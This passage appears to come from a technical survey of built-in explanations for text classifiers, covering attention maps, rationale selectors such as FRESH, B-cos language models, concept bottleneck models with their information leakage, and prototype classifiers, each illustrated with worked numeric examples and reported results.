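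Rollout and flow both matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did, and Abnar and Zuidema found flow more reliable than rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods only with raw attention, and used no benchmark that defines relevance independently of BERT. It proposes a method that also uses gradients and produces a separate map for each label. Rollout and flow use only the attention weights, so they would give the same map for why the film review was "positive" and for what spoke for "negative". They also count the full weight of an attention sink, however short its vector is.

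Most of these experiments used recurrent classifiers or BERT, and some of the tests are hard to apply to language models. Serrano and Smith counted how many weights they had to remove before the label changed. They warn that when a model chooses from a whole vocabulary, almost any change might alter the top choice, so the count would be weak evidence of which weights mattered.

### What an attention map does show

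An attention map accurately records the proportions in which one head combined the vectors it received. In some tasks, these proportions also correspond to something people can check, such as which source word each word of a translation comes from. Kobayashi and colleagues compared human markings of these word pairs with the attention in a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector lowered it to 25.0%. A standard word-alignment program scored 28.4%. However, the average error rate over all layers was 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for weighted vectors, so a map from a randomly chosen layer would usually have been a poor guide.

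Even a translation model can work well with little attention on the matching source words. Pruthi and colleagues trained an English-to-German model to move attention away from those words. The share of attention on them fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. An attention map can suggest which words to test, but finding out whether the output depends on them still requires changing the words and rerunning the model.

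## Can a classifier be made to show the words it used?

The simplest classifier that shows its words gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the passage:

logit = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here wₜ is the weight of the word at position t, and b is a constant. If "superb" has a weight of +2.9, "drags" has a weight of −0.9 and everything else is zero, the film sentence gets a logit of 2.0. Those two weights are both the explanation and the whole computation. No encoder mixes the words before the sum, so this classifier avoids the problem with attention maps.

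The drawback is that a word has the same effect wherever it appears. A classifier should label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Adding "not" to "good" must therefore lower the logit, while adding it to "bad" must raise it. But "not" has only one weight, so no choice of weights gets all four right. With weights of +1.5 for "good", −1.5 for "bad" and −2.0 for "not", "not good" correctly scores −0.5, but "not bad" scores −3.5, which is lower than "bad" alone.

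One solution is to give phrases their own weights. Gao and colleagues describe additive models with an extra term for each pair of inputs. In such a model, a weight of +4.0 for the pair "not bad" would bring the phrase's logit to +0.5. A person can still read the model, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, most of which never occur in the training data. If the designer keeps only pairs of adjacent words, the model has no term linking "not" to "good" in "not a very good film".

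*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) compares a linear model with a recurrent network at predicting the star ratings of beer reviews, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The linear model used words and two-word phrases, which gave it 2.5 million features when trained on 260,000 reviews, and its mean squared error was 0.0154. The network had 323,000 parameters and reached 0.0087 on the same amount of data. Training the linear model on all 1.58 million reviews lowered its error to 0.0100, which closed most of the gap with the network trained on 260,000.

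Its explanations were more disappointing. When Lei and colleagues extracted the words and phrases with the highest weights for a beer's appearance, only 38% of the extracted words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. An additive model's explanation is exact, so it can reveal that the model has learned the wrong clues, though it can't correct them. In this case, the model relied on words about other things.

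### A selector and a predictor

To keep the accuracy of a neural network, Lei and colleagues split the classifier into two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector processes the whole passage and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then randomly keeps or drops each word according to that probability, and the kept words form the rationale. The predictor computes the output from the rationale alone, so it cannot use any of the dropped words, however complicated it is.

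Nobody marks the right words during training. The two networks learn together from the labels alone, by minimising

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is any place where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The λ₁ term keeps the rationale short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. The table shows the calculation for the film sentence, with a label of 1 for "positive", invented predictions, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02. Lei and colleagues also set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their main experiment.

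| Rationale | Words kept | Switches | Penalties | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| "acting is superb" | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "superb" | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "drags", "superb" | 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Of these rationales, the objective favors "superb". It omits the complaint about the plot, which an accurate account of a mixed review would probably mention. The objective rewards words that are enough to predict the label, and evidence on the other side makes that label harder to predict.

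On the beer reviews, when the method selected about 14% of the text, 96% of the words it chose for appearance came from the right sentences, compared with 81% for a model that ranked words by attention. The figures for smell were 95% and 88%, and for palate 80% and 65%. Predictions from a small part of the text were nearly as accurate as predictions from all of it. On a forum for computer questions, the method found similar questions slightly better using rationales averaging 12% of the text than using the full question bodies, presumably because the bodies contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

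Beer reviews are an easy case, though. Yu, Chang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) that reviewers often cover each aspect in a single sentence with a clear verdict. A selector that only recognises the topic of a sentence will then find nearly all the right words.

### Learning from a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss. This requires a loss that changes smoothly, but each word is either in the rationale or out of it. Computing the average loss over all possible rationales would avoid the problem, but a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them.

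Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few rationales at random from the selector's probabilities p(z) and estimated the direction from those. The estimate rests on an identity:

gradient of the average cost = average of [cost(z) × gradient of log p(z)]

where z is one choice of words. In effect, each sampled rationale becomes less likely in proportion to its cost, so cheap rationales gain at the expense of expensive ones. The method, known as REINFORCE, is correct on average but noisy, because a handful of samples has to stand in for an enormous number of possibilities. Other researchers replace the random draw with a smooth approximation. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a common version, the Gumbel-softmax.

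In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues found both approaches hard to train, and the models tended to select the whole text or none of it. When the researchers retrained Lei and colleagues' design from five random starting points on short film-review sentences, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

Their alternative, FRESH, never trains the two parts together. (The paper brought together both sides of the attention dispute, since its authors are Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace.) It has three steps:

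1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the importance of each word, for instance by attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone, and use only this one for predictions.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful. Even if attention misrepresents the first classifier, the final classifier receives only the extract. The table gives F1 for the better variant of each method, and all results use BERT-type encoders.

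| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Checking answers against a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost almost nothing on long film reviews but nine points on review sentences. Those sentences average 17 words, so the classifier had to decide from three or four words.

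Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the label from the extracts. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with continuous FRESH extracts and 84% with a random passage of the same length. For checking answers, the figures were 69% and 65%, compared with 87% for the words that human annotators had marked. On that task, the extracts were barely more useful to people than random text, even though the classifier did nearly as well with them as with the full passage.

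### When the choice of words contains the answer

These designs guarantee that the predictor used no word outside the rationale. Yu and colleagues show why this doesn't imply that the words in the rationale are the reason for the decision.

Suppose the selector always keeps only the first word of a positive review and only the last word of a negative one. The predictor receives the passage with blanks in place of the missing words, so its input shows the position of the remaining word, and it only has to learn that "first" means positive. For the film sentence, the rationale would be "The". The loss is 0.03 for one word and one switch, plus a squared error of about zero, because the selector has already classified the review from the full text. This is lower than the 0.05 for "superb", so the training objective favors the meaningless rationale.

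The code can also be hard to notice. For "The plot sparkles but the acting is wooden", the same selector would keep "wooden", which looks like a good explanation.

Trained models don't usually produce anything so tidy, but Yu and colleagues did find some rationales that made no sense. One reviewer described a beer as cloudy and full of sediment and said it looked "pretty gross". Lei and colleagues' design kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice from this review. Yu and colleagues suspect that the danger is greater with yes-or-no labels than with the finely graded ratings in the original experiments, because graded ratings give the selector more feedback.

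They propose adding a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector now pays an extra penalty of

max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

where Lₚ is the predictor's error, L꜀ is the third network's error and h is the gap the designer wants between them. With h = 0.5, take the rationale "The" and suppose errors of 0.05 for the predictor and 0.10 for the third network, which can easily recognise a positive review that still contains "superb". The penalty is 0.45. If the selector keeps "superb" instead, the third network is left with "The plot drags but the acting is". Its error might rise to 0.90, and with a predictor error of 0.15 the penalty disappears. In the beer example, the full version of their model kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

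Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale minimises their objective if it is short, sufficient and leaves little information in the words it omits. But training may not find such a rationale, and the objective still allows the selector to signal the label through its choice of words. For example, a selector could always include "superb" and add "The" only when the review is positive. The predictor could then rely on "The", even though the rationale also shows the real evidence.

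FRESH makes such a code less likely in another way. The final classifier plays no part in training the selector, so the two cannot develop a code together. But the first classifier still processes the whole text. If it classifies a mixed review as positive, it may score "superb" higher than "drags", and the final classifier then receives only the praise. The first classifier has already weighed the praise against the complaint, and the explanation doesn't cover that step. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily show why it selected a particular rationale, or how the final classifier uses it.

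Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with Their Social Attribution* (2021) argues that people who see highlighted words assume the model picked them as evidence for its decision, and that a select-then-predict model gives no grounds for this assumption. The paper proposes reversing the order, so that the model decides from the full text, then selects supporting words, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. This gives up the guarantee that nothing else played a part in the original decision, but it makes the highlight roughly match what people take it to mean.

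The selector can also be trained on words that people have marked. Jain and colleagues tried this on two tasks. On the clinical trials task, it helped FRESH a little and Lei and colleagues' design considerably, but it helped neither on the answer-checking task. This training makes rationales more plausible, in that they are more like human ones, but it doesn't determine how the predictor uses them.

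### One linear map for each passage

B-cos language models process every word, without a selector, and are designed so that the final logit can be split exactly into one contribution per token. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea from image recognition.

It starts from a fact about ordinary networks. Many of their non-linear steps amount to multiplying by a number that depends on the input. The ReLU function, for example, passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so for any given input it multiplies each value by 1 or 0. Once the input is fixed, the whole network is (at least approximately) a linear formula:

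f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

Multiplying each token's vector by its part of W(x) gives that token's contribution. But in an ordinary network, the term b(x), which comes from constants added throughout the network, can't be attributed to any token. W(x) also tends to be noisy, with large values for words unrelated to the task.

B-cos networks remove the constants and replace each linear step with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

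where ŵ is the weight vector w scaled to length one, and the cosine measures how closely x and ŵ point in the same direction. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear step with a weight vector of length one. With a larger B, poorly aligned inputs count for less. Take two inputs of length 2, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary step gives 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9 to 1. With B = 1.5, the results are 1.71 and 0.06, a ratio of 27 to 1. Since ŵ has a fixed length, the network can't get a large output by making the weights bigger. It has to learn weights that point in the same direction as the patterns that matter for the task.

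The remaining parts of a transformer fit the same scheme. For a given passage, the attention weights are fixed numbers, normalisation divides by a fixed number, and a residual connection adds the identity matrix. Every layer is then a matrix, and multiplying the matrices together gives a single W(x) for the entire network:

logit = W(x)x = contribution of token 1 + … + contribution of token n

Unlike attention weights, these contributions go all the way back to the input vectors, and the context is inside W(x).

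The drawback is that W(x) can vary from passage to passage about as freely as the network allows, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to restrain with their stability condition. An exact breakdown of one logit therefore doesn't predict the logits for other inputs. Suppose the contributions are +2.6 for "superb", −0.8 for "drags" and +0.2 for the rest. They add up to exactly 2.0, but deleting "superb" needn't leave −0.6, because the other words would then have a different W(x).

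#### Converting a pretrained model

Wang and colleagues convert a pretrained model such as BERT into a B-cos model instead of training one from scratch. They delete its constants, remove the activation function from its output layer and replace its linear steps with B-cos steps that start from the original weights. Fine-tuning then teaches the model the task and repairs the damage from the conversion at the same time. On film reviews, the converted BERT reached its best validation result after about 4,300 training steps, compared with 6,700 for ordinary fine-tuning.

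Accuracy fell by about one to two points on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, it fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, which means about 50% more mistakes. With 20 rounds of extra pretraining after the conversion, accuracy on film reviews recovered to 92.9%.

The next table compares the B-cos explanations with the best score from any of six post-hoc methods on an ordinary BERT. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are in percentage points, averaged over deleting or keeping 10 to 90% of the tokens. For the third test, Wang and colleagues joined two texts with different labels, such as a sports story and a science story, and measured how much of the positive contribution for each label fell on the text with that label. An explanation that ignored the labels would score 50.

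| Test | Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Best post-hoc | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| | B-cos | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Best post-hoc | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| | B-cos | −1.3 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| Joined texts (higher is better) | Best post-hoc | 84.5 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| | B-cos | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

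B-cos explanations score best in almost every comparison, but the scores come from different models, so they reflect the model as well as the explanation method. A model whose probabilities drop sharply when any words are removed will get high comprehensiveness scores with almost any sensible ranking of the words. The ablation experiments suggest that this matters, because the simple method of multiplying inputs by gradients scored 19.2 for hate speech on the ordinary BERT and 44.9 on the B-cos BERT. The B-cos explanation scored 59.7 on that same B-cos model, so it does add something, but perhaps less than the table suggests. The best post-hoc score on hate speech also rose to 58.7 when the underlying BERT was trained with a method that Chrysostomou and Aletras designed to make explanations more faithful, although its sufficiency was much worse.

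There is one direct comparison of a B-cos model with a select-then-predict model, again on hate speech. A BERT model that first selects a rationale, and that was also trained on human-marked rationales, was slightly more accurate than the B-cos model (80.1% versus 78.6%), but its comprehensiveness was only 36.1 and its sufficiency was 16.5.

Wang and colleagues also had five people rate, from 1 to 5, how easy explanations of 100 predictions were to understand and how well they matched human reasoning. B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than three strong post-hoc methods on both. These ratings measure plausibility, and a B-cos explanation may look better partly because a larger B concentrates the contributions on fewer words. Each B-cos explanation took 0.08 seconds to produce, compared with 0.76 for the fastest of four post-hoc methods.

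Raising B too far makes the model more biased. In the hate-speech data, people had labelled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as toxic. The ordinary BERT classified 53% of these examples as toxic, while the B-cos model classified 57% as toxic with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. The explanations make this bias easier to spot because they show the contribution concentrated on that one word, but the conversion to B-cos made the bias worse.

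A list with one number per word still can't properly explain "not good". The network handles the phrase, and the combined contribution of "not" and "good" usually has the right sign. But the contribution of "good" alone is positive in some passages and negative in others, even when the overall sentiment is the same, because the effect comes from the two words together. For this reason, Sun describes explanations that score pairs of tokens. In fact-checking, for example, a name in the claim may matter only because the same name appears in the evidence.

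The conversion also works for models that generate text. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, and both predicted text about as well as the originals. One test used examples such as a sentence about Juana and Kristi followed by "Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The B-cos explanation of the Llama model almost always ranked the relevant earlier name first. Each explanation covers a single predicted token.

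### Texts with holes in them

Most of these results depend on deleting words and rerunning the model. This test is flawed because a classifier trained only on complete sentences may never have processed text like "The plot drags but the acting is". If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive", some of the drop may come from losing the praise and some from the strangeness of the text, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much comes from each. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, because keeping only 10% of a review can leave a string of disconnected words.

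Replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them helps only a little, because BERT's pretraining masked only a small share of the words in a passage and ordinary fine-tuning masks none. Wang and colleagues warn that replacing a word with a vector of zeros also distorts the input. Their test with joined texts avoids the problem because it removes nothing. B-cos explanations had their smallest advantage on this test, and on film reviews they were slightly behind.

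Select-then-predict models partly avoid this problem. Their predictor is trained on rationales, so a rationale by itself is a normal input. Text with the rationale removed is still unlike its training data, so comprehensiveness scores remain doubtful.

The general remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune a classifier on a mixture of complete texts and texts in which they have masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. The classifier learns to base its decision on the remaining words. If every word is masked, it should fall back on how common each label is. The definition behind Steerling-8B later included the same requirement, called validity.

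When the method was applied to 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts stayed about the same, and statistical tests were used to check that masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. Explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful. This makes sense, because those methods had relied on the same unfamiliar texts as the tests. Measuring faithfulness also now took little enough computation to allow a direct search for the ranking of words with the best score. But the measurements apply to the classifier with the extra training, so they don't show whether explanations of a classifier already deployed without it are faithful.

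## Can a classifier decide through named concepts or similar examples?

An explanation that scores each word in a restaurant review might highlight "waited" and "hour", but the reader still has to infer that the service was slow. A concept bottleneck makes that inference part of the model. The classifier first scores the passage on named concepts, such as "food quality" and "service", and then computes the label from those scores alone.

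Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying species of birds. In a text version, the backbone turns the passage into a hidden state, a concept layer turns the hidden state into k scores, and the last step is usually a plain sum:

logit = b + w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the score of passage x on concept i, and wᵢ is that concept's weight. Unlike the weights in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's template, these weights are the same for every passage, so a person only has to learn them once. All of the neural network's flexibility is in how it computes the concept scores.

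### Correcting one score

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier scores a restaurant review on four concepts, each from −1 to +1. The review reads "The fish was superb and the prices were criminally low, but we waited an hour to order." The classifier wrongly treats "criminally" as a complaint about the prices. A person notices the mistake and changes the price score to +1.

| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
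|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 2.0 | +0.9 | +1.80 | +1.80 |
| Service | 1.5 | −0.7 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Value for money | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.80 | +1.00 |
| Atmosphere | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logit for "positive" | | | −0.05 | +1.75 |

The probability of "positive" rises from 0.49 to 0.85, and the label changes. Unlike deleting words, this intervention leaves no hole in the text.

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of such corrections on real text. Accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.8% on news topics and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres, so most of the mistakes remained. The gain also depends on which scores a person corrects. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that with the same number of corrections,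 an informed choice of scores could cut the error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline.

### Finding concepts without hand labelling

Training a bottleneck requires concept scores for every training text, and hiring experts to assign them is expensive. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), Tan, Cheng and colleagues used concepts such as "Food", which a restaurant review can praise, criticize or not mention. They supplemented human labels with concepts and labels from ChatGPT.

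*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Text Bottleneck Model, which needs no human labels for its concepts. It starts with an empty list of concepts. In each round, GPT-4 receives texts that the current concepts fail to separate and proposes a new one. For example, if the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but complains about the short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review. Adding "menu variety" separates them. The system keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions, and stops after 30 rounds.

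GPT-4 scores a passage by answering a multiple-choice question about each concept and quoting a snippet as evidence. Each answer becomes +1, 0 or −1, and a linear layer combines these values. With 250 training examples for most tasks, the classifier averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment tasks, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, the classifier averaged 74.5% and GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%. The gap was widest for fake news, where the classifier scored 75.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 95.0%.

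Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into separate judgements, whereas the truth of a claim in a news story may depend on when somebody made it. A linear layer can't represent that kind of dependence. GPT-4's concept scores were also worse for fake news. Their median correlation with crowd workers' answers to the same questions was 0.32, compared with 0.81 for restaurant reviews.

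The Text Bottleneck Model needs GPT-4 for every new passage, so Bhan and colleagues don't consider it a concept bottleneck in the strict sense. Its concept scores determine the label, so it meets the criterion for a built-in explanation, but that explanation doesn't cover how GPT-4, itself a black box, interpreted the text. A trained concept layer has the same limitation, because its scores come from the backbone.

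### CB-LLM, step by step

Labelling every concept in every text with a language model soon becomes impractical. For one dataset of 560,000 encyclopedia entries and 476 concepts, it would take over 266 million queries. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called CB-LLM. Its classification version has five steps:

1. **Concept generation.** ChatGPT receives one request per label and lists concepts typical of texts with that label. For restaurant reviews, these include "Overpriced" for the negative label and "Amazing flavors" for the positive one.
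2. **Automatic scoring.** A sentence-embedding model turns the text and each concept name into vectors, which tend to be similar when the meanings are similar. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's provisional score.
3. **Automatic correction.** A score survives only if it is positive and the concept came from the list for the text's true label. Every other score becomes zero.
4. **Training the concept layer.** The backbone and a new concept layer learn together to reproduce the pattern of corrected scores.
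5. **Training a sparse final layer.** Negative concept scores become zero, because a negative score for "good service" could mean either bad service or no mention of it. A linear layer then learns the label, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

After training, a new text passes only through the backbone and these two layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, as the backbone. The black box is RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning.

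| Task | Concepts | Without correction | With correction | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 208 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics | 216 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 476 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues compared CB-LLM with a baseline they built by combining the methods of Ludan's and Tan's groups, using a Llama model to label 1,000 texts per dataset. CB-LLM was less accurate than this baseline on three of the four tasks without the correction step, but more accurate on all four with it.

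In the human evaluation, crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept name fitted the texts that scored highest for that concept. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the rival model 2.75, although they tied at 3.47 on film-review sentences. Workers also compared explanations from the two models side by side, and half of their answers favoured CB-LLM.

The drawback of the correction step is that it puts the true label into the concept scores. Suppose a reviewer loves the lobster, complains about the price and still gives a positive rating. "Overpriced" comes from the negative list, so its score becomes zero, and the concept layer learns to ignore the complaint. In a negative review, the same complaint keeps its score. The layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". This helps predict the label, but the name "overpriced" no longer quite describes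 the score.

Some of the published examples suggest such a mismatch. One of the five highest-scoring sentences for "Great chemistry between actors" praises Salma Hayek's performance as Frida Kahlo and mentions no other actor. The concept layer may have learned to detect praise for acting in general.

Sun and colleagues also removed "Overpriced" from the trained Yelp classifier, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about high prices in 79% of these reviews. In the other 564, either the language model missed the complaint or the "Overpriced" score had responded to something else.

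### When "service" also means food

A concept score can also leak hidden information without any such correction step. Suppose a classifier uses a single concept, "service", to predict whether a customer will come back. Customers come back only if both the food and the service were good, and all four combinations of good and bad food and service are equally common. The classifier computes its logit as 40 × (service score − 0.85).

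| Food | Service | Comes back? | Service score | Logit | Probability of coming back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Yes | 0.90 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Bad | Good | No | 0.80 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Good | Bad | No | 0.20 | −26 | about 0 |
| Bad | Bad | No | 0.10 | −30 | about 0 |

With a yes-or-no service score, the classifier could not distinguish the first two rows, so its accuracy would be at most 75%. With the scores in the table, it can reach 100%, because the gap between 0.90 and 0.80 encodes the quality of the food. Checking the concept's accuracy would not reveal this, since the score is above 0.5 exactly when the service was good. But the explanation for the second row would attribute the prediction to slightly weaker service when the real reason was the food.

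Even a factually true correction can change the classifier's answer from right to wrong. If a person confirms that the service in the second row was good by raising the score to 1, the logit becomes 6 and the probability becomes 0.998, which gives the wrong answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition of this kind of leakage. Write I(A; B) for mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. A score ĉᵢ leaks information about another concept cⱼ if

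I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the true value of the concept. In the example, food and service are independent, so the right-hand side is zero, but the service score still reveals something about the food. Replacing cⱼ with the label gives the corresponding definition of task leakage.

Many designers train the concept layer and the final layer jointly, minimising the label error plus a multiple of the concept error. This encourages leakage, because any hint about the label that fits into a concept score lowers the total. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept layer first, without the labels, isn't enough to prevent leakage. They trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives using images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to decide from the first network's two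 scores whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true concept values were always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%.

The scores were informative because a probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A seven may look slightly more like a four than a two does, and the second network can use the resulting difference in scores. The same could happen with reviews if a detector of good service gives higher scores to reviews with a warm tone, since people who liked the food also write warmly.

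### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the label. Accuracy was high with continuous scores but close to 50% with yes-or-no scores, as expected when the concepts are unrelated to the label. In the restaurant example, yes-or-no scores would reduce accuracy from 100% to 75% and lose the distinction between slow and terrible service. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even yes-or-no scores can leak information, because enough individually meaningless answers can together describe the input in detail.

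They also tried adding an unnamed unit to hold the information that the named concepts missed. In a toy problem, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the designers named only two. Without the extra unit, leakage let the classifier rank a positive example above a negative one 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network that used the true values of the two concepts. Adding the unit didn't fix the leakage, because the unit didn't reliably learn the third concept. Making the concept scores uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

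Bhan and colleagues use a separate channel for information that the concepts miss in their text classifier, CT-CBM. A 9-billion-parameter language model tags the training texts with topics, and an algorithm groups these into candidate concepts. CT-CBM adds concepts a few at a time, favouring ones that matter to the original classifier and are easy to detect in its hidden states. The separate channel, called a residual channel, runs alongside the bottleneck during training. The researchers remove it once the model does nearly as well without it.

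The next table compares CT-CBM with CB-LLM, using BERT as the backbone and concepts from a procedure based on Tan and colleagues' work. Concept F1 measures how well a model detects which concepts are present, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Label accuracy: black box | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concept F1: CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 56.0 | 74.5 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 56.0 | 92.9 |
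| Legal clauses | 95.6 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 | 80.2 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 29.2 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 29.8 | 84.5 |

On film genres, CB-LLM chose the right label 91% of the time although its concept F1 was only 30. Its concept scores evidently contained enough information to identify the genre, but often didn't match the concepts they were named after. This fits leakage, but the low F1 could also reflect how the concepts were tested. Bhan and colleagues had to convert CB-LLM's continuous scores to yes or no, and a language model supplied the correct answers. CT-CBM's task was also easier because it used 12 to 18 concepts, which it had selected partly for being easy to detect, while CB-LLM used 41 to 78. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the residual channel.

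High concept F1 would not rule out leakage either, as the restaurant example shows. A detectable concept can also have a poor name. When Bhan and colleagues replaced "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" with "AI" in a business story, CT-CBM relabelled the story as science and technology. Its explanation was a shift from "Financial terms" to "Security and identification methods", names that describe neither company.

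Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a classifier that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. If a list for classifying animals omits "scales", the remaining concepts may not be enough to identify a reptile. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when a person has set all the concepts to their true values. This addresses the faulty correction in the restaurant example. Evidence from images suggests that a model with leakage can still be accurate and respond usefully to corrections.

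It doesn't make the displayed reason correct, however. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But an explanation that omits the food is easier to deal with than one that labels the food as service. Some leakage may be acceptable to someone who wants to correct predictions, but it defeats the purpose of checking whether a classifier relies on a forbidden clue.

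### Deciding by similar examples

Prototype classifiers avoid the problem of naming concepts by comparing each text with prototypes, which are learned reference points tied to training examples. For instance, the explanation for classifying a review as positive might be that it resembles three positive reviews in the training data.

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduced ProSeNet, a recurrent network with prototypes that matched the accuracy of other methods on four kinds of sequence data. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) added prototypes to a transformer, alternating between training the prototypes and training the rest of the model. The resulting model detected propaganda as well as BART-large, the encoder it was built on, and better than BERT-large.

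In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) give each label the same number of prototypes, which are vectors in the same space as the encoded texts. The model computes the distance from a new text to every prototype, inverts the distances so that close prototypes count for more, and passes the results to a linear layer. Before training, this layer gives each prototype a weight of +1 for its own label and −0.5 for the others.

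Suppose there is one prototype per label, and similarity is one divided by distance. A review at a distance of 0.5 from the positive prototype and 2 from the negative one has similarities of 2 and 0.5. With the starting weights, the logit for "positive" is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and the logit for "negative" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.90.

Training minimises

λ₀ × label error + λ₁ × D(own) − λ₂ × D(other)

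D(own) is the average squared distance from a text to the K farthest prototypes of its own label, and D(other) is the average squared distance to the K nearest prototypes of other labels. The second term therefore pulls texts and prototypes with the same label together, and the third pushes those with different labels apart. The three λ values add up to one. On film reviews, accuracy was highest with λ₀ = 0.3. Giving more weight to the label error lowered accuracy and produced worse prototypes.

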